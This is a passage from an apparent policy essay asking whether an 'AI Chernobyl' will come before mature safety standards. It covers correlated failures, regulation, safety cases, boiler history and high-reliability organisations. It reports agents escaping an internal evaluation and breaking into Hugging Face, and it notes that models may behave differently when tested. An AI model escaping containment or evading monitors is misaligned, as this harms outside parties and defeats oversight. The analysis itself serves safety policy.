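Identical models create a different problem. Imagine a thousand banks, each with a one in a thousand chance of losing its systems for a week in any given year. If the causes are independent, about one bank fails each year, and after four years there are about four cases to study. Now suppose that all the banks run the same AI model, and that the only cause of failure is a flaw in that model, which also has a one in a thousand chance of appearing each year. The average is still one bank failure a year, but now all thousand banks fail in the same week, about once every thousand years on average. The chance of four years without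 a failure is only about 2% if the causes are independent, but more than 99% if the banks share the flaw. A few years without failures is therefore weak evidence that banks running the same model are safe, because they would probably see none even if the model had the flaw.

Fukushima is a real example of this, because one tsunami caused three reactors to lose their cores within a few days. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of losing its core in a given year, and the causes were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a trillion. Multiplying small probabilities together is valid only if the failures are independent, and copies of one model share the same flaws. Madduluri makes a similar point about software, where many companies that look separate depend on the same few widely used providers.

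The damage from accidents may also be very uneven. According to the World Nuclear Association, Chernobyl is the only accident at a commercial power reactor in which anyone has died of radiation. By that count, the death toll was still zero on 25 April 1986, the day before the accident, after three decades of operation. Analysts call damage like this heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up most of the total.

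When accident sizes have a heavy tail, past losses can be a poor guide to future ones. Suppose that accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Small, medium and large accidents then contribute equally to the total damage over a long period. If they instead become only about three times rarer, each step up in size contributes roughly three times as much damage as the one below it, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest event so far. The average damage per accident never settles, because sooner or later a new record raises it again. Nobody knows whether AI accidents follow such a pattern, because too few have caused measurable damage. But if they do, people should expect to see a long list of harmless incidents whether or not a disaster is coming.

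Defences also improve, which could bring the rate down. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. Nuclear power gives some support to the hope that better defences will reduce accidents. The World Nuclear Association cites a 2010 estimate by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, that the calculated frequency of a large release of radioactivity fell by a factor of 1,600 between the earliest reactors and the newest designs. That calculation has the weaknesses already described, and the improvement took about half a century. Public alarm may help too. If Hinton's prediction frightens banks into rehearsing a week without their computers, it could fail because they prepared, which would not show that he was wrong about the danger.

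The length of the forecast period affects the probability more than any of these refinements. At a steady 10% a year, half of what Laplace's rule gives for the full four years, the chance of an accident is 41% within five years and 65% within ten. At that rate, even a sceptic who dismisses the forecasts for 2027 as badly argued would have to consider an AI Chernobyl more likely than not by the mid-2030s, unless defences improve faster than the number and reach of the agents grow.

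## Whether safety standards will arrive first

People who expect an AI Chernobyl soon often say it will come before anyone has agreed on how to prevent one. By December 2026, AI developers were subject to several laws and had made many promises, so whether this prediction is right depends on what counts as a mature safety standard.

A mature standard has four parts: a measurable requirement, a test that predicts how the product will behave in use, an inspector who does not answer to the company, and a penalty. A steam boiler, for example, must hold its working pressure with some margin. An inspector fills it with cold water and raises the pressure to perhaps one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding. The inspector works for the state or an insurer, and an owner whose boiler fails is not allowed to use it. Without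 the test, the inspector and the penalty would be of little use, because nobody could tell which owners to punish.

### The rules by December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in setting safety standards. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots and agents, and for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover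 or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Europe therefore has an inspector and a penalty, and the inspector, the AI Office, has started work. It sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Some questions were about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies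 had changed.

An inspector who relies on the company's answers is only partly independent. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, joined by researchers, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a developer used. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

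The measurable requirement is much less advanced. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out what a legal duty means in practice. A company that follows one can presume it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the first standard, on quality management, came out that month and the others were still in draft. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, the ones most likely to power an escaped swarm.

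Instead it points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Most large developers have signed the code, but Meta has not, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The missing standards also helped delay the law. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, due that August, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research gives the lack of standards as one of the reasons. National authorities will enforce most of these duties, and many are behind schedule. By March 2026 only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be its point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August.

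The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to adopt public safety measures, report catastrophic risks and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the outside audits called for in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and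 no court can enforce it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a much stricter draft in June. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that certain uses or actions of a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is close to the threshold for an AI Chernobyl. Licensed auditors would have visited the largest developers every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But the auditors would have checked each company against its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan would have found the audit easy to pass.

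In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). None of the three speakers on a Washington panel in December confidently expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). One speaker, industry representative Matt Schruers, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure.

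| Rule | Date | Measurable requirement | Test that predicts behaviour | Independent inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Broad duties, no technical standard requested | None agreed | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | One standard published, the rest in draft | In draft | National authorities | Fines |
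| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer's own safety plan | None | None | Fines |
| House draft | June 2026, not law | The developer's own safety plan | None | Licensed auditors, twice a year | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Legislators can also postpone a statute's deadlines, as Europe's did, or weaken a rule before it is ever applied. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a version based on notifying people. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but no court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

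### Safety cases and the missing test

In other hazardous industries, when no single test can show that a system is safe, the company has to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to make such an argument that a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

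Suppose a developer wants to train agents to find flaws in software. The main claim of its safety case is that the training will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer breaks this down into smaller claims that it can support with evidence:

- The agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence is a record of what happened when a team of specialists tried to get out.
- If they did get out, a monitor would raise the alarm within minutes. The evidence is the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that the monitor caught.
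- Someone on duty would then stop the training in time. The evidence is a series of timed drills.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and check whether one flaw would defeat several of them, such as a stolen password that gives access to the network and also disables the alarm. The July break-in would have refuted the second claim, because OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

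On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that would require structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. The company says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

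In OpenAI's review process, a second employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the training stops automatically. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

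This is a serious procedure, and a dissenting report might well have embarrassed the designers of the RBMK. But the people with a veto work for the company that loses money if training stops, and no law requires competitors to adopt the same procedure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

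At the end of November OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models crossed an agreed capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity and other evaluations.

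Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a passage, look up the probability p that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, and calculate

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Although the formula is exact, a standard based on it would be imprecise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity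 could show when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work, which needs a different test.

That test is the hardest of the four parts to supply, partly because AI models, unlike boilers, may behave differently when they are being tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution gave this as one reason benchmarks do not always predict what a system will do in the real world. She also called the evidence from current AI testing thin.

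### How long it took with boilers

American steamboats began to explode soon after they came into wide use. In 1816 the boiler of the *Washington* blew up on the Ohio River and killed several people. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, ran experiments, partly with federal money, to find out why boilers burst, and in 1836 it proposed safety rules. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people.

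The 1838 law required inspections but did not define a sound boiler, and the shipowner paid the inspector. After another series of disasters, Congress passed a law in 1852 that limited boiler pressure, required a yearly water-pressure test, and set up a federal inspection service. That gave passenger steamboats a standard with all four parts, 36 years after the *Washington*. Rules for factories took far longer. Massachusetts adopted binding rules in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. The country's mechanical engineers completed a model national code in 1914, which other states adopted one at a time.

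Engineers had worked out much of what to require before the laws passed, but legislators acted after people had died. If AI follows the same course, the accident will almost certainly come before the standard, because it will be what prompts legislators to pass it.

The history of one industry doesn't show that safety standards usually follow disasters. Boilers are a familiar example because so many of them exploded, and an industry that had good rules from the start would be less well known. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models five years later, without an AI Chernobyl to prompt it. Governments now make rules much faster than Congress did in the nineteenth century.

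The closest parallel to AI in 2026 is the period between 1838 and 1852, when the law required boiler inspections but inspectors had no agreed test. Several American proposals for AI audits also lack an agreed test. They may also let companies pay their own auditors, as owners once paid boiler inspectors. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the December panel, said his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Boilers burst so often that engineers could compare the broken ones and learn what had gone wrong, which gave boiler inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors lack.

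### The race as a calculation

A short calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that accidents happen at a rate of r a year today, that the rate doubles every d years, and that mature standards arrive after T years. At time t the rate is r × 2^(t/d). Adding this up over every moment from now until T gives the expected number of accidents before the standards arrive:

N = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1).

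The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−N), the same formula as for a constant rate, with N in place of rate × time.

The numbers below are invented. They assume that r is 0.05, or one accident every twenty years at today's rate, and that the rate either doubles every year or stays the same.

| Years until standards arrive | Chance of an accident first, rate doubling every year | Chance of an accident first, constant rate |
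|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% |
| 5 | 89% | 22% |

When the accident rate is rising, most of the danger falls in the last year or so before standards arrive. In the three-year case, more than half of the expected accidents fall in the third year. A one-year delay in standards would therefore add many more accidents than arriving a year early would prevent.

Of the three inputs, T has the strongest effect, whatever the starting numbers. Starting from the 40% case, halving r lowers the chance to 22%, doubling d lowers it to 23%, and halving T lowers it to 12%. When the wait is longer, doubling d can lower the chance more than halving r does. Halving T always leaves half as many expected accidents as doubling d does. It also always lowers the chance more than halving r does, because it removes the later and more dangerous half of the wait.

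But r is the input that people know least about. If it were ten times lower, the chance over three years would be 5%, and if it were ten times higher, more than 99%. People who agree on every date in the AI Act could therefore still disagree about whether safety standards will arrive first. T is more useful for policy than r because legislators and standards bodies have some control over T.

The European record gives a rough idea of T. The standards bodies took 41 months to publish the first standard for high-risk systems. If the Commission requested one for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, it would appear in June 2030, about three and a half years after December 2026. With the invented rates, the chance of an accident by then is just over half. A first standard on quality management would not be a test of behaviour, so the full set would take longer. But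 the standards bodies now have experience, and an alarmed Commission might hurry them.

Uncertainty about T can itself raise the chance that an accident comes first. Suppose standards are equally likely to take one year or five, for an average of three. The chance of an accident first is then 48%, compared with 40% if they were certain to take three years, because the risk rises more with a five-year wait than it falls with a one-year wait.

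The calculation also assumes that standards arrive all at once, but parts of a standard come into force at different times, and some could slow the rise in danger long before the last one is ready. For example, a duty to report incidents is useful even if nobody has agreed on a test.

### Other rules, early rules and licences

Some existing laws already apply to AI in power stations, banks and hospitals. During negotiations over delaying the AI Act, some in the EU argued that medical devices already have their own laws and that the Act would regulate them twice, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update*. The final compromise left national authorities in charge of some AI systems that would otherwise have come under the AI Office, including those in financial institutions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports. People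 who regard AI as a normal technology tend to prefer regulating it through existing laws and authorities.

Sector regulation is a good answer to part of the problem, because it can make accidents smaller. A banking regulator that makes banks practise restoring their records from backups limits the damage whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal or a flood. That could shorten a week without payments to an afternoon, which would no longer be an AI Chernobyl. But only rules for developers can make this kind of accident rarer, because the banking regulator has no say over how a developer tests its agents, and an agent that escapes from a test belongs to no sector. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to run the agents that broke into it.

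Another objection is that standards written too early may measure the wrong thing. Karan Bhatia, who runs government affairs at Google, said at the conference Computer Weekly covered that AI is moving too fast for traditional methods of governance. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold, and a law that exempted it might give people false confidence. The June House draft partly addressed this problem by having its audit rules expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when criticising a different three-year clause that would block state laws.

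The objection is strong against fixed thresholds and particular tests, but much weaker against duties that would be useful whatever the right measure turns out to be, such as keeping records that nobody can alter, reporting incidents and letting outsiders inspect. Forbidding shipowners to pay their own inspectors, for example, did not require settling any question about steam. Waiting for the perfect test would also leave inspectors with nothing to do while the danger may be growing.

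At the same conference in May 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI should follow medicine, aviation and nuclear power, with "the onus on the developer" to show that a system is safe enough. In law, this would mean that a developer needs a licence before releasing a model. At present, a company can release a model if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. A licensing rule would make the company wait until it could show that the model was safe, even if no adequate test existed yet.

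The American government has considered something similar. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible system of clearance before release to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell said that the White House had quietly begun discussing such a system with the big developers, and that this would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

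A regulator with the power to block AI models also needs a test for deciding which ones to approve. According to Gilman, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because it had shown hacking abilities in testing, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Without a published test, outsiders could not judge whether the restrictions were lifted because the model had become safer, because the suspension had been a mistake, or because the company had lobbied well. A licensing office without a test would have to either block every advanced model or approve them on the developers' word.

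Requiring a licence to release a model would also not address some of the danger. It would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because those agents escaped from an internal evaluation. To prevent that kind of accident, regulators would have to license training and testing too, and inspect unreleased models.

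## What basic institutional competence consists of and what it has achieved

Licences, audits and safety cases depend on how an organisation works from day to day. Many people who compare AI with Chernobyl believe that basic institutional competence, the routine good practice of other hazardous industries, would be enough to prevent an AI accident on that scale. Nearly every organisation would claim to have it, so the phrase is useful only if outsiders can check the claim.

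### Eight practices that an outsider can check

The nuclear industry tried to make good intentions checkable after 1986. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) expanded on the term that the agency's advisers had coined five years earlier, and it includes a long list of questions for judging a plant and its managers. A shorter list of eight practices fits an AI developer as well as a power station:

1. A named person can stop the work. Groups under pressure tend to carry on until everyone agrees to stop, so somebody on duty needs the authority, and the duty, to act alone. In Beirut, thousands of tons of ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertiliser, lay in a port warehouse for six years while officials wrote to each other about it. According to *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, many of them could have acted, but each decided that it was someone else's problem. The fertiliser exploded in August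 2020.
2. Every test has written limits. The team decides in advance how long the test may run, which systems it may touch and what will end it. If staff can rewrite the limits on the spot, they fit the plan to whatever has just gone wrong, as the night shift at Chernobyl did when it accepted 200 megawatts instead of 700.
3. Someone independent reviews dangerous work. The reviewer should lose nothing by refusing permission. Until 1984 the Soviet committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the RBMK's design, according to the IAEA's 1992 report.
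4. Test systems are separate from live ones, so that a mistake damages only a copy. For an AI agent, this means a machine with no route to the internet and no working passwords. The Chernobyl engineers had no copy, and the pumps in their experiment were the ones cooling the reactor.
5. Somebody reads the monitoring. Logs that nobody reads help only the investigators afterwards, and too many alarms are almost as bad as none. At Three Mile Island more than a hundred went off, and the operators could not tell which ones mattered. An inspector can check this practice with the planted misbehaviour and timed drills that support a safety case.
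6. Staff can report mistakes without punishment. Managers learn about most small failures only from the people who were there. If they punish honest reports, they will get fewer of them, which looks like an improvement on paper.
7. The organisation quickly tells anyone it may have harmed. A company that hears of a break-in the same day can change its passwords and check its records. In 1986 the Soviet authorities left the nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, in their homes for about 36 hours.
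8. Every known fault has an owner and a deadline. In February 1977 the RBMK's chief designer proposed that an emergency shutdown should also push short control rods into the core from below. Nine years later most of the reactors, including Unit 4, still did not work this way.

None of these practices requires understanding what happens inside an AI model. If basic institutional competence is enough to prevent an AI Chernobyl, developers could prevent one without first solving the scientific problem of making models trustworthy.

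An organisation can also have all eight on paper without having any in practice. Soviet rules required a reactor's designers to list every departure from the safety regulations in the plant's safety report, so that someone could compensate for it. The report for Units 3 and 4 listed none, although the emergency shutdown system alone broke several of the regulations. An inspector who checked only that the report existed would have missed this. Three state bodies approved the report, and because there were officially no violations, nobody devised measures to compensate for the real ones.

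### The preventability test

Under the preventability test, an accident counts as preventable if at least one measure that was already known and affordable, and needed no new science, would have stopped it.

The test is easy to apply to Chernobyl because the 1992 investigators recorded what people had known and when. In late 1983, the control rod fault showed up in start-up measurements at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 as well as at Ignalina. The Kurchatov Institute pointed out that shutting down a reactor after cutting it to half power could raise the reactivity, and thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

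| Measure | Did people know of it? | Cost | Would it have stopped the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the rods so that no water lies beneath the graphite | Yes, engineers proposed it after the 1983 measurements | New rods for every RBMK | Probably |
| Keep the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, not 15 | Partly, since a 1980 study had linked fewer rods to greater instability | Extra absorbers and richer fuel | Very probably, if the operators had obeyed |
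| Abandon the test when the power would not reach 700 megawatts | Yes, the figure was in the test plan | A delay | Yes, that night |
| Let operators raise no more than 150 rods all the way | Yes, the chief designer recommended it | Almost nothing | Doubtful |
| Keep the emergency cooling connected | Yes | Almost nothing | No |

The number of rods in the core mattered because it determined whether the shutdown button would slow the reaction or initially speed it up. Researchers calculated after the accident that an emergency shutdown slows the reaction strongly with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, but speeds it up for the first eight seconds with the equivalent of seven. The chief designer proposed a limit of 150 fully raised rods before the accident. The limit was cheap and dealt with the right fault, but it fails the test because operators could have obeyed it and still run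 the reactor with the equivalent of three to five rods, fewer than on the night of the accident.

Abandoning the test was the easiest measure that would have prevented the accident, but it would have left the faulty rods in place for the next crew. Redesigning the rods would probably have protected every crew, though nobody is certain what set off the surge.

The Soviet Union could evidently afford the larger measures, because it paid for them after the accident. The designers had let the void coefficient become strongly positive to get more energy out of each load of fuel, so a safer core cost more to run, and after 1986 the operators accepted that cost. Soviet officials also reported that they had cut the time for lowering the rods from 18 seconds to 12 and installed a separate set of 24 emergency rods that act in less than two and a half seconds.

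The test judges organisations, such as the institutes that had the 1983 measurements, not the individuals on duty.

Almost any accident looks preventable afterwards. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had warned about the seals, but Yudkowsky argued that NASA could have prevented the accident only by attending to every warning that seemed equally severe. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* quotes his argument and disagrees, because it finds no other warning that was as severe. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor responsible for the seals, had been raising the problem for six months, and the company recommended a delay the night before the launch. Thiokol reversed itself after NASA challenged the recommendation and Thiokol's managers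 met without the engineers.

The post is more convincing about Challenger, but Yudkowsky is right that the effort of heeding one warning should include the effort of acting on every warning of that kind. If an organisation gets fifty equally alarming warnings a year and each takes a week to investigate, heeding the one that mattered takes fifty weeks of work. The RBMK case passes even this stricter test, since it can't have been common for two plants to measure the same fault in an emergency shutdown system. Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight, because they show what people believed before they knew the outcome.

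### Two meanings of "competence would prevent it"

Someone who says that competence would prevent an AI Chernobyl may mean either that a competent organisation would not have the accident or that the organisations building AI will be competent enough to avoid it. Evidence that good practice works does not show that the accident will not happen, though people often draw that conclusion.

Good practice would very probably have prevented the Chernobyl accident, but nobody with the power to insist on it did so. Psychologists at a laboratory of the Soviet nuclear ministry studied the plant's staff before and after the accident and compared them with staff elsewhere. The state commission that reviewed the results described the Chernobyl workers as no better and no worse than those at other nuclear plants. Replacing them with an average crew would have changed little, because the usual practice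 at Soviet plants was itself inadequate.

The gap between the two meanings widens as the number of developers grows. In an invented example with ten developers, a competent one has a 0.1% chance of causing an AI Chernobyl in any given year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. If all ten are competent, the chance that at least one causes an accident is about 1% a year. If one of the ten is careless, it is about 6%. Even if the other nine became perfect, it would still be 5%, so most of the danger can remain when the industry's average standard is excellent.

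Some evidence from before the 2026 incidents suggested that developers were not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran two exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to respond quickly to a loss of control at a frontier developer. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. An exercise's results depend on the scenario its organisers invent, so this is a reason for concern more than a measurement of readiness.

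### Organisations that seem to have managed it

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying these organisations, and the organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined the research, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group called its subjects high-reliability organisations. The original cases were the American air traffic control system, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric with its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

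The Berkeley group observed ordinary work, whereas accident research usually starts with an accident. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier credits this kind of fieldwork with reinvigorating the study of high-risk organisations.

La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that authority in these organisations shifted with conditions. In quiet periods people followed the rules and the chain of command. When work became intense, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Air traffic controllers, for example, would gather around a colleague with a crowded screen and help spot conflicts. For certain emergencies everyone had a rehearsed role. On the carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking anyone, and would not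 be punished for being wrong. Many of these sailors were about twenty years old and would leave within a few years, so the ships did not depend on a few veterans.

*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes what people in high-reliability organisations do from moment to moment as "collective mindfulness", a shared habit of looking for signs that something is going wrong. People treat small failures as symptoms, distrust simple explanations, keep an eye on the actual work, practise recovering from surprises, and let those who understand a problem handle it. For example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. Most organisations would find it hard to thank someone for a mistake that had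 just disrupted the whole day's work, but the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck the next day.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) draws on an account by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who describes the idea behind this research as a belief that well-designed organisations can make up for the failings of the people in them.

Critics object that the researchers chose their cases because they had succeeded. Suppose a hundred organisations each have a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, whatever their managers do. After ten years, about sixty will have had none. A researcher who studies only those sixty will find drills, checklists and devoted staff, and may credit these habits for what was luck. To learn whether the habits matter, researchers also have to study the forty or so organisations that had accidents.

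The more chances an organisation has had to fail, the less luck can explain a clean record. As with AI's accident-free years, a large number n of operations without an accident rules out only accident rates above about 3/n per operation. If an air traffic system handles ten million flights without a collision, the chance of a collision is therefore below about one in three million per flight. Diablo Canyon's first reactor entered commercial service only in 1985, and a few quiet years there showed almost nothing, because even a mediocre reactor would usually get through them without an accident. The Berkeley studies are thus good evidence that air traffic control was safe but weak evidence that the nuclear plant was, and they could not prove which habits were responsible in either case.

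Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that reliability is not the same as safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, and a system is safe if it does no harm. When the operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button, the control rods began to move down as designed, which probably made things worse. Leveson and colleagues also point out that the organisations in the original studies worked with well-understood technology. A carrier crew lands the same few types of aircraft thousands of times, whereas an AI developer may be testing a model that can do things last month's could not, so its staff have much less routine to perfect.

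### What airlines achieved in fifty years

High-reliability research describes a few exceptional organisations, but commercial aviation improved as a whole industry. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has measured the risk for decades by asking how likely a passenger is to die after boarding a randomly chosen flight. His worldwide figures, which he updated with Jan Reig Torra in 2024, are these:

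| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, which means that it halved about every nine years.

One practice that people credit for this is confidential reporting, which grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting scheme. NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely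 to report their mistakes to the regulator that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Airlines also changed how crews talk to each other. In December 1978 a United flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel but did not insist, and the plane ran out and crashed, killing ten people. United began to train captains to listen and junior officers to speak up, and airlines around the world now teach similar courses. Crash investigators independent of the regulator publish their findings, and manufacturers have to correct the faults the investigators find.

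Better machines account for a good part of the improvement in airline safety, including more reliable engines and instruments that warn crews about nearby ground. But airlines worldwide buy from the same few manufacturers, and their safety varies widely. Barnett found that in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was about 36 times that in the safest group. Older aircraft and poorer airports explain some of the gap, but management and regulation probably explain much of the rest.

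Competent institutions have also relapsed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The American regulator had weakened its checks by leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, although people in aviation had learned long before that checks should be independent.

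Airlines are the best evidence that an entire industry can become competent, but it took them decades and many crashes. Each crash destroyed one or two aircraft and left wreckage for others to study. Learning from accidents would do much more harm if an AI accident could stop a country's payments for a week. AI developers would have to learn mainly from near misses, as airlines could have learned from the United crew's near miss in 1974. They would also have to learn faster than airlines did, because halving the risk every nine years would not offset a danger that grew even half as fast as some people fear.

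### Why some expect ordinary practice to be enough for AI

The best-known case for expecting AI to develop as other technologies have is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. They write that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In September 2025 they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would expand the framework into a book.

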